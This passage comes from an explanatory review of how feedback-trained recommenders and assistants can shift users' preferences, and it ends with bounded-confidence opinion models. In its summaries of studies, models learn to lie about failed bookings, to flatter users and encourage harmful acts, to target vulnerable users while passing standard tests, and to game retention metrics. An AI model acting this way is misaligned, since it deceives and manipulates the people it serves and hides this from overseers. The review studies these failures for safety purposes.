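An obvious fix is to record the user's preferences at the start and use them to score every round. If Bob starts in his natural state, ten rounds of conspiracy theories now total −1,000, so the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, exposing him in every round totals +1,000. If he then recovers by chance, the best policy is to expose him again, which makes him a conspiracy theorist again, even though he would now object. This is lock-in, and regular retraining may not end it, because Bob asks for more conspiracy theories each time the developer checks his preferences.

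An assistant could acquire such an objective if its developer learned a reward model from a user once and then optimised the assistant against it over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them.

Scoring an assistant by a user's initial preferences can also push the user away from them. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. By his initial preferences, the best thing an assistant can do is motivate him to write. He becomes a poet, finds he hates it, and from then on would rate each round at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. The assistant earns nothing for changing Derek's preferences, but they change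 as a result of actions that his old preferences rated highly.

A developer could instead score outputs by the preferences the user would have had without the system. The system would then get no reward for changing her preferences to make her easier to please. This objective also avoids one kind of lock-in, because it allows for changes of mind that the system didn't cause. But somebody has to estimate those preferences, and a tutor would get no credit for tastes that the pupil would never have developed alone. It also wouldn't help Derek, whose ambition would have lasted without an assistant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits some undesirable influence or risks a system that does very little.

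### What the horizon changes

Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the user if the horizon is long enough. The proof assumes two cognitive states, a finite number of states and actions, no chance in the transitions, and an action that permanently changes the user's cognitive state. It also assumes that, after the change, some policy earns a higher average reward per round, by the changed user's evaluations, than any policy could earn without changing her. The result doesn't settle whether a developer could avoid this by keeping the horizon short.

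The reason is the same as for the switch to favourable articles. Changing the user loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain recurs in every round, so a long enough horizon makes up for the loss. The theorem doesn't establish how long that is in practice, or whether a real training run would find the policy. Strictly, it doesn't apply to Bob, because he recovers when the exposure stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

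Shortening the horizon removes this incentive, but it also rules out useful plans whose benefits come after the horizon. A tutor with a horizon of one exercise has no reason to teach a skill that won't help until the tenth. A short horizon also makes the learner ignore delayed harm. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait wins the next click but makes users distrust the recommendations, so a learner with a horizon of one always chooses it, while a learner with a longer horizon avoids it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

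The Meta chatbot that signed off too often after being trained on hearts is a real case of the same problem, since it was rewarded for single messages. Han and colleagues found that the version with the largest weight on hearts said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and that both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. A reward that covered the rest of the conversation would have included the loss from ending it early. To fix the problem, the team reduced the weight on hearts. This got rid of the repeated goodbyes and reduced the loss in predicted helpfulness from 16% to 4%, but it also gave up about two-thirds of the extra hearts.

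### Short-sighted learners that act as if they were not

A learner's horizon can also be hard to determine. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that were meant to optimize only for the current round but could do better later by changing the data they would face. They call an incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it, and tested which training methods keep it hidden.

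In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. Learners that maximise only the current round's reward should therefore never cooperate, and with ordinary training they almost never did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner was still adjusting only to the current round's reward, but those that had cooperated earlier were now scoring better, so the method copied them.

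A simple learner without any such population also failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so in its experience cooperation went together with good scores.

Context swapping, the remedy tested, moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one's investment benefits whichever learner comes next. In the simple tests, this cut cooperation to nearly its ordinary level, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with a small population.

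They also simulated a news site. Showing a type of user an article always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who liked what they saw came more often. Any recommender would therefore change users' interests, so the experiment measured how much the selection of learners added to this drift. Over 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more drift when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. Context swapping did not work well on the news site, which is the setting most like a real product.

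Companies do something like population-based training when they test several versions of an assistant on live traffic and keep the one that brings the most users back. Even if each version learned only from single responses, this selection favours effects that take days to appear. Choosing among a handful of versions is weak optimisation, but it extends the effective horizon beyond the one used in training.

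### Charging for the change

A developer who can't remove the incentive might predict how far a recommender will shift its users' preferences and penalise the shift. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this on simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each user's preference was represented as an angle, and users started near 130°. The researchers made users' choices less random around two other angles, so that a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users' preferences towards them.

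They trained one recommender on the next choice only and another on total engagement over many rounds. They then valued the content users chose according to three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had if they had seen random content. The objective for the penalised versions included all three values, weighted equally.

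| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Many rounds, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One round, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Many rounds, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning over a long horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users' choices had no value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-round recommender shifted users in the same direction, though less. Adding the penalty made the long-horizon recommender do far better on both other measures but reduced its engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

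Those figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real developer would have to learn a model of users from their past choices, so the researchers trained one on simulated histories. A penalised recommender trained against this model did nearly as well as before. But the model overestimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, as judged by the preferences users would have had under random content. It estimated 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but its errors were largest for the ones that shifted users most, which are the ones a penalty has to catch.

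Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Random content stands in for having no recommender, but it can change users' preferences too, as it did in the news model. Comparing users with their initial preferences penalises any change, including change that comes from learning. Using both baselines, as the experiment did, is a compromise.

The form of the penalty matters too. A one-time penalty of 1,000 for converting Bob would only delay the point at which converting him earns more reward, from the third round to the thirteenth. A penalty of 100 for every round of exposure would remove the incentive at any horizon. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping both the total shift away from a baseline and the shift in any single step. Extra engagement can't make up for exceeding a cap, but a cap depends on the same predictions and choice of baseline as a penalty does.

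### Language models and simulated thumbs

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from existing content, a language model can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each cycle, the model held conversations of one or two rounds, and training then made its well-rated responses more likely and its badly rated ones less likely.

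Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had gone through. It encouraged users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, and it agreed with extreme political views. The simulated users already wanted those answers and the model learned to give them, so most of this isn't drift in users' preferences.

The exception is a setting in which users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. Those who went ahead had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users into going ahead. Here the reward depended on changing the user, with a horizon of only two rounds. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

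In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell them apart from the background information it had about each user, and it encouraged the 2% while behaving properly with everyone else. It did this even when the background did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. A shared assistant can therefore treat people as differently as a personal one would, and average results will hide it. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this model scored the same as the original.

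Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have been falsely reassured.

The other remedy was to have a different model, GPT-4o-mini, check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The team tried several versions, including a written set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In the therapy and political settings, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned from the borderline cases that got through and became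 openly harmful. In most settings, filtering also discarded a large share of the conversations, leaving less data to train on.

The team also tried horizons of up to ten rounds. Training became unstable and the harm didn't increase much, so these runs are not a good test of whether longer horizons do more harm.

A later experiment, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), found a similar pattern with audiences. It trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, using the choices that 20 simulated people made between pairs of texts. Misleading or otherwise harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in one model's posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same training method, disinformation in the other model's posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people also preferred the trained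 model's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 choices. The simulated audience never changed and each choice was independent, so the models gained nothing from misleading anyone beyond that one choice. If readers believed such texts, any change in their opinions would be a side effect.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a real assistant is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

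OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In a longer account on 2 May, it explained that the update had included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment and published no test of the thumbs data alone, so how much that data contributed is unknown.

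User approval also influenced the decision to release. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and users in the small live test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The live test, like the training, relied on users' approval, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem in a model that had learned to win that approval.

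OpenAI then said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when live tests looked good. These changes are promising because they don't rely on users' approval. OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. If users tire of flattery, this longer horizon will count against it, as with clickbait. But if satisfaction means whatever users report later, the longer horizon also rewards an assistant for changing users so that they are satisfied with it.

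The faulty version was in use for only a few days, and neither account reports whether anyone's preferences changed. The episode is evidence only about how feedback changes an assistant.

### How much of the agreeableness comes from feedback

Two studies from late 2026 make it harder to blame sycophancy on feedback in general. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. It is less clear whether learning to predict text is enough on its own to produce sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language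 Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, and that a later check on OpenAI's models did not. Yang, Zehr and colleagues' three models learned from fixed datasets and not from their own users' reactions, so the result doesn't rule out the thumbs data as a cause of sycophancy in GPT-4o.

It also matters who gives the feedback. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared preferred and rejected answers in three datasets. The preferred answer was more often the more validating one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often because the user was right. For moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, though, the margin was −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values from annotators in five countries, and 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote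 on answers to their own questions, which is closer to pressing a thumbs-up button.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models whose judges were told to play those values down. Placing a profile of the user directly before her question increased inappropriate agreement by more, 6.97 points across 14 models, without any training. A personal assistant could therefore become more agreeable just by storing information about its user.

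### Training an assistant to bring people back

The theory predicts the most trouble when a learner maximises something like long-term return. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, did this with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, from gaining an insight to coming back within days, and used the model to choose between candidate replies in 1,500 conversations with simulated users.

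Choosing replies only by how likely the user was predicted to return raised retention by only 0.78 percentage points, as estimated by a separate model, compared with 1.54 for a mix of 26 signals. A single reply has so little visible effect on whether someone returns that these predictions give little basis for choosing between replies. Choosing only for the user's agreement with the chatbot raised retention by 1.47 points. So a long-term incentive may be hard to act on directly but easy to act on through a short-term signal correlated with it.

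Users whose chatbot sought only their agreement also wrote 2.4 fewer words per message and showed fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that users disclosed less rather than felt better, and they treat the result as sycophancy. But agreement is ambiguous in the same way as approval in the rent example, because it also rises if the user adopts the chatbot's view.

The researchers' remedy was the mix of 26 signals, which left distress and negative feelings roughly unchanged. They chose the weights by hand and rejected a mix with higher predicted retention because users disclosed less with it. Predicted retention was easy to inflate. One training method raised it by 7 points even though the model had collapsed into repeating a filler token.

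About 6,700 users got the released version for three weeks, and a similar number used the old one. The released version raised the share of users who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.60 points. Its users expressed more insight and positive feeling, and agreed with the chatbot more. The test didn't measure symptoms or preferences, so it can't show whether people came back because the chatbot helped them more or because they had come to depend on it.

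Measuring users' reactions better doesn't settle this either. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns directly from live feedback. Watch time rose by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% when the recommender learned from a reward model, and the report argues that real feedback reduces the risk of exploiting errors in such a model. That is plausible, but live feedback is the same real-time reward that favoured converting Bob, because it comes from users as they are now, including any change the recommender has caused.

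How far ahead users plan also matters. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who decide deliberately whether to engage with content but impulsively how long to stay. Users who plan far enough ahead can steer an engagement-driven algorithm towards their true interests by being selective about what they engage with, while the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. The foresight required can be considerable, but letting users send a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, can reduce it a lot.

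## How bounded-confidence models produce one cluster, two or many

Most of the users discussed so far have interacted only with a learner, but people also influence one another. To judge a learner's effect on a population, we need to know where the population would have ended up without it. Bounded-confidence models give one such baseline. Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion dynamics and bounded confidence*, used them to study when people who influence one another reach consensus, polarise or fragment.

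### Averaging without a cut-off

The simplest models have no bound of confidence. In DeGroot averaging, which takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, person i gives each person j a fixed weight w_ij. Her weights add up to 1, and in each round her opinion becomes the weighted average

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t)

A group ends in consensus if everyone gives some weight to their own opinion, influence always runs both ways, and the network connects everybody, directly or through others. Nobody can move above the highest current opinion or below the lowest, and influence from others keeps moving the people at both ends inwards until the range of opinions shrinks to zero, though more slowly if links are weak.

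In 1964, the psychologist Robert Abelson proved that averaging produces consensus unless the network falls into unconnected parts. The result puzzled him, and he asked what one would have to assume to get the opposing camps that researchers find in real communities (recounted in Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz, 2016, *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*). It isn't enough for influence to weaken as opinions get further apart, because even weak influence eventually brings them together.

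In bounded-confidence models, people influence each other only when their opinions are within a distance ε, so the network of influence changes as opinions change. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues compare fixed and changing networks in a simulation of 100 people, linking those whose starting opinions differ by less than 0.15. All 100 people converge if these links stay fixed, but several lasting clusters form if the links are updated as opinions change.

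### The two models and what mathematicians have proved

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, everyone updates at once:

x_i(t+1) = the average of x_j(t) over everyone with |x_j(t) − x_i(t)| ≤ ε

The average includes the person herself. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, two random people meet in each step. If their opinions differ by at most ε, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + μ · (x_j(t) − x_i(t))

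and the same with i and j swapped. At μ = ½ they meet halfway. According to Deffuant (2024), in *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model*, the first model was meant for panels of experts who see everyone's opinion, and the second for farmers who talk to one another in pairs.

The main theorems assume that everyone has the same ε. *Bounded confidence opinion dynamics* (Bernardo, Altafini and colleagues, 2024) reviews those for the Hegselmann–Krause model, which always stops after a finite number of rounds. Any two people then either agree exactly or are more than ε apart. For the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, Gómez-Serrano, Graham and Le Boudec (2010) proved that the population separates into clusters too far apart to interact. The opinions in each cluster then move toward the cluster's average, usually without ever reaching it. None of these theorems gives the number of clusters.

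The models also differ in whether the population's average opinion can change. In a Deffuant–Weisbuch meeting, two people move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average never changes. Under Hegselmann–Krause, it can. With ε = 0.21, for example, three people at 0, 0.2 and 0.25 move to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.225, which raises their average from 0.15 to about 0.158. The average is guaranteed to stay the same if the starting distribution is symmetric about it. A population's average opinion can therefore shift without any outside influence.

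The Hegselmann–Krause model also preserves the order of people's opinions on the scale. If a gap wider than ε opens between two neighbouring opinions, it is permanent, because people on each side average only with others on the same side and so cannot cross it.

### Six people, round by round

Take six people, A to F, who start at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With ε = 0.21, each person at first listens only to her immediate neighbours. The Hegselmann–Krause rule gives the following rounds:

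| Round | A | B | C | D | E | F | Gap between C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.767 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.192 | 0.261 | 0.411 | 0.589 | 0.739 | 0.808 | 0.178 |
| 4 | 0.226 | 0.288 | 0.420 | 0.580 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 0.159 |
| 5 | 0.312 | 0.312 | 0.379 | 0.621 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.243 |
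| 6 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.334 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.332 |

In the first round only A and F move, because everyone else has one neighbour on each side, both equally far away. The movement then spreads inwards, and for four rounds the group seems to be heading for consensus, with C and D closer together in round 4 than in any earlier round.

The centre splits in the next round. By round 4, A has come within 0.194 of C, so C starts to count A's opinion as well as those of B and D. This moves C from 0.420 to 0.379. F pulls D in the opposite direction, the gap between C and D widens to 0.243, and they permanently stop counting each other's opinions. In round 6 each side settles on its own average. The group split because its most extreme members had moved close enough to the centre to influence the people there.

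If everyone had kept their original neighbours, as in DeGroot averaging, all six would have ended at 0.5. The cut-off therefore determines who listens to whom at the start and also adds new listeners later. An assistant that kept C and D within range a little longer could have changed the outcome.

Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, the same six people can form different clusters depending on who meets first. If C and D meet first and compromise at 0.5, nobody else is within 0.21 of them. A and B can then agree only on 0.1, and E and F only on 0.9, which makes three clusters. If B and C meet first and then D and E, those pairs settle at 0.3 and 0.7, while A and F stay at 0 and 1 with nobody in range.

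### How many clusters to expect

Larger populations give more regular results. Studies usually start with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1 and vary the confidence bound, ε. *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) computes the outcomes for an idealised infinite population by tracking the share of people at each of 1,001 positions.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model, the population reaches consensus when the confidence bound ε is about 0.19 or higher. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, the main cluster splits in two when ε falls below about 0.27. A population with ε = 0.23 therefore reaches consensus in the first model but polarises in the second. The models differ only in whether people hear everyone in range at once or one person at a time.

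The consensus threshold of 0.19 doesn't hold in every simulation. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues put it at 0.23 in simulations with 1,000 randomly placed people, and Lorenz never got consensus at 0.19 with 300 people. Our six people polarised at 0.21, where Lorenz's infinite population would have reached consensus.

For smaller bounds, the number of large clusters is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down, or five at ε = 0.1. Clusters form from the outside in. People near an end of the scale can interact only with people on one side, so they move inwards and bunch together. The bunch then attracts people within ε on its inner side, which leaves a gap. The people beyond the gap form a new edge, where the process repeats. Each cluster therefore collects people from about ε on either side.

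This is only a rule of thumb. *On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity* (2008) reports that Hegselmann–Krause clusters typically end up about 2.2ε apart, although the theorem guarantees only that they are more than ε apart. Wider spacing means fewer clusters. At ε = 0.05, where the rule gives ten clusters, Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues usually found about eight.

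### Stragglers and slow mergers

Clusters are harder to count in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model because small ones, called minor clusters, form at the ends of the scale and between the large ones. They form in the same way that A and F were left alone above. If the people around someone happen to compromise with others first, they may move out of her range before she meets any of them. Lorenz's calculation shows that minor clusters are a regular feature of the model, although in small simulated populations they may consist of a few outliers or nobody.

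So "consensus" at ε = 0.27 means one large central cluster and possibly some people at the extremes who never joined it. For everyone to join, ε has to be about 0.5. Fewer people are left out when everyone compromises in smaller steps (a lower μ). In *Bounded confidence model on growing populations*, Gandica and Deffuant (2023) found that sizeable minor clusters appear consistently when the population grows, whereas in a fixed population they are much smaller and appear erratically.

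In the Hegselmann–Krause model, a few people tend to draw two large blocks together if they sit between the blocks and are in range of both, even when the blocks are out of each other's range. Each block includes these people in its average and so moves slowly towards them. A block of 100 people with one person 0.15 away moves by 0.15/101, or about 0.0015, per round. The population looks settled for a long time, and then the blocks come within range of each other and merge. In Lorenz's calculations, the longest such process took 21,431 rounds.

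Real people won't hold thousands of rounds of discussion on one issue, so if a model reaches consensus only after 20,000 rounds, we would observe polarisation in practice.

### When a wider bound leaves people further apart

One would expect a larger ε to bring people closer together. Our six people are a counterexample:

| Bound ε | Final opinions | Distance between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | nobody moves | (six separate people) |
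| 0.2 to 0.219 | 0.334 and 0.666 | 0.33 |
| 0.219 to 0.25 | 0.313 and 0.687 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 0.289 and 0.711 | 0.42 |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | 0.264 and 0.736 | 0.47 |
| 0.35 and above | 0.5 | 0 |

With a wider bound, A starts to influence C earlier, while A is still close to 0, so A pulls C further out. The two clusters move apart as ε grows, until at 0.35 the bound is just wide enough for C and D to keep influencing each other.

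In larger populations, raising ε can even increase the number of clusters. Lorenz (2006) lowered ε step by step from 0.3 in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*. At 0.19, consensus gave way to two large clusters with a small one between them. From 0.174 down to 0.152, the outcome switched irregularly between three clusters and consensus, and three clusters became stable only below 0.152. The return to consensus depends on the slow bridging described above. It appeared with 1,001 evenly spaced people but not with 101.

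Hegselmann conjectured in 2004 that for any ε, however small, some number of people with evenly spaced opinions would reach consensus. Lorenz's simulations suggest this is false, but according to *A rigorous formulation of and partial results on Lorenz's "consensus strikes back" phenomenon* (2021), nobody had yet disproved it.

Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, corrected his 2002 paper's suggestion that behaviour changes smoothly as ε grows. He now describes the transitions as "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". He also gave an algorithm for finding every value of ε at which the process changes. It sets ε to the smallest gap between any two people, runs the model, and records the smallest distance in any round that was too large for one person to influence another. That distance is the next value of ε that changes the process, and the algorithm repeats from there. The boundaries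 in the table above come from this method. For example, 0.219 is the distance between A and C in round 3.

Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that for a given starting group the outcome changes at only finitely many values of ε, so in principle one can check every possible outcome. The changes can be abrupt. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions a case, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in ε turns consensus into five clusters.

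The algorithm needs exact fractions, because an ordinary computer's rounding errors can change whether two people count as in range. When ε = 0.2, D and E start exactly at the limit. Standard computer arithmetic makes 0.8 − 0.6 slightly larger than 0.2, so a program may separate E and F from the others in the first round and leave them at 0.9 permanently. Bernardo and colleagues use the same group with ε = 0.2 and get the correct, symmetric result.

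Deffuant reran Lorenz's calculation after changing the starting share of people at each central position by up to 0.1%. In Lorenz's version, consensus had returned for bounds between about 0.15 and 0.175 on the 0–1 scale. With the noise added, the population in that range typically ended in two clusters of unequal size, one closer to the centre than the other. No real population starts perfectly evenly spread, so the returning consensus is probably an artefact of the symmetric starting distribution. Near a threshold, whether the model predicts one cluster or two depends on details that nobody could measure.

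### People with different bounds

People presumably differ in how far an opinion can be from their own before they ignore it. Lorenz (2008), in *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence*, simulated 1,000 people under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, half of them closed-minded (ε = 0.11) and half open-minded (ε = 0.22). The population ended in four large clusters when everyone had the lower bound and in two when everyone had the higher one. The mixed population reached consensus, apart from small groups at the extremes, even though both bounds were below 0.27.

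If everyone is open-minded, the two growing clusters quickly absorb everyone in the centre. In a mixed population, the closed-minded people in the centre leave more slowly, so a small central group survives. Open-minded people can then move towards this group and gradually bring the closed-minded members of the outer clusters with them.

The drawback of mixing open-minded and closed-minded people is that the average opinion is no longer stable. Suppose an open-minded person at 0.5 meets a closed-minded one at 0.7. The first moves to 0.6, the second stays at 0.7, and their average rises from 0.6 to 0.65. Such one-way moves can add up. When Lorenz repeated the simulation with the same starting opinions but different random meetings, the population formed two clusters that both drifted towards 0. In a Hegselmann–Krause example with 20% open-minded people, a slightly uneven start was enough to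 move the average from 0.475 to 0.748.

A few open-minded people can also settle between closed-minded ones without bringing them together. If two closed-minded people stay at 0.1 and 0.5 and a third person listens to both, her opinion moves ever closer to 0.3. She influences neither of them, and the group neither reaches consensus nor splits into separate clusters.

Hegselmann–Krause populations with mixed bounds do not always settle down. For two decades researchers believed they would, though nobody could prove it, until Etesami and Touri (2026) gave a counterexample with only six people in *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge*. In *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2026), which studies a variant called the bounded influence model, 53 people start in five clusters, and two of the clusters approach a cycle that repeats every 55 rounds.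 Both examples are specially constructed, and mixed populations usually do settle in simulations.

### A cut-off with exceptions

The models assume that people never respond to an opinion more than ε from their own. This is a strong assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether real people have such a cut-off. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues relaxed it by giving each person in the model a 0.1% chance in each round of taking any given out-of-range person into account. All the clusters eventually merged into one, however small ε was.

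A 0.1% chance is a larger relaxation than it sounds, because the main simulations had 1,000 people, so someone with a narrow bound heard almost one distant opinion per round on average. Still, a smaller chance would presumably only delay the merger. In another version of the model, the chance of being influenced falls gradually with distance but never reaches zero. With a steep fall, all 20 runs ended in consensus, after about 30,000 rounds on average. Clusters can therefore last a long time without a complete cut-off, but they need one to be permanent.

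A different kind of noise restores the clusters. Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues let people occasionally switch to a random opinion, to represent outside influences or newcomers replacing those who leave. With a 10% chance of switching per round, clusters persisted even though people sometimes listened to distant opinions. A cluster can last because it loses some members to random switches but gains others who land nearby. At 50%, switching was too frequent for clusters to form. A 10% chance is high if a round represents one conversation, but more plausible if it represents a year.

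### Starting opinions and networks

The thresholds above assume that opinions start evenly spread. If six people start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, they remain in two clusters even at ε = 0.35, where the evenly spaced group reached consensus. If six people start between 0.4 and 0.6, they agree in one round at ε = 0.21. Only the size of ε relative to the starting opinions matters, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves the number of clusters unchanged. There is no general classification of which starting distributions lead to which outcomes, and Lorenz's survey calls this the main open problem.

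The thresholds also come from models in which everyone can hear everyone else in range. In simulations in Lorenz's survey, the Hegselmann–Krause consensus threshold was about 0.5 instead of 0.2 when people could hear only their contacts on a social network and the number of contacts did not grow with the population. However, *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks* (Molignini, 2025) found a range in which adding links made consensus less likely.

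In models with several issues, Lorenz reports that adding independent issues raises the bound needed for consensus, while adding issues that compete for one fixed budget lowers the bound. Independent issues raise it because they give people more ways to be too far apart to influence each other.

### Why two clusters are not divergence

In both basic models, every new opinion lies between opinions that people already hold, so the highest opinion can never rise and the lowest can never fall. This is true for any ε and for mixed bounds. A mixed population can reach consensus near 1, but only if somebody started near 1.

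Our six people polarised, yet the range of their opinions shrank from 1 to 0.33, and the average distance between two of them fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The two sides moved closer together even as they stopped influencing each other, with the average opinion of the lower three rising from 0.2 to 0.33 and that of the upper three falling from 0.8 to 0.67. Only C and D ended up further apart than they started, at a distance of 0.33 instead of 0.2. If surveys find that two political camps are moving further apart, a basic bounded-confidence model cannot explain it, even when it predicts the number of camps correctly.

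Divergence needs an additional force, such as repulsion. Kann and Feng's *A Repulsive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics in Polarized Communities* (2023) adds one, with members of the US Congress who want to distinguish themselves from rivals in mind. In the model, each link in a network either attracts or repels. Attractive links work as in the Hegselmann–Krause model. Across a repulsive link, two people within ε of each other push each other away with a force equal to ε minus the distance between them, so the push is strongest when they nearly agree and disappears at ε. With ε = 0.21, rivals at 0.45 and 0.55 move to 0.395 and 0.605 in one round, then stop because they are 0.21 apart.

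In a larger group these pushes add up. Kann and Feng show that if n people all repel one another and start within ε of each other, they end up spread over a range of (n − 1) · ε. Six such people with ε = 0.21 would cover 1.05, more than the whole scale from 0 to 1, so the model needs a scale without fixed ends. In simulations with both kinds of link, the final spread depended mainly on the ratio of repulsive to attractive links. A wider bound brought people together as usual when attraction dominated, but drove them further apart when repulsion dominated, because it put more rivals within each person's range.

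Content from outside the group can also make opinions diverge without any repulsion. With ε = 0.21, two people at 0.2 and 0.8 are too far apart to influence each other, but each can be influenced by a source that never changes its position, at 0 and 1 respectively. If each person averages her opinion with that of her source, they move to 0.1 and 0.9 in the first round and to 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. The distance between them eventually grows from 0.6 to almost 1, although each has only moved towards an opinion close to her own.

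## Learners that choose which opinions people meet

In the basic Deffuant–Weisbuch model, people meet at random. On a platform with a personalised feed, a learner selects many of the opinions each user meets. It doesn't need a position of its own, because it only passes on what other people have said. People more often like and click on opinions close to their own, so training on user feedback leads the learner to favour those opinions.

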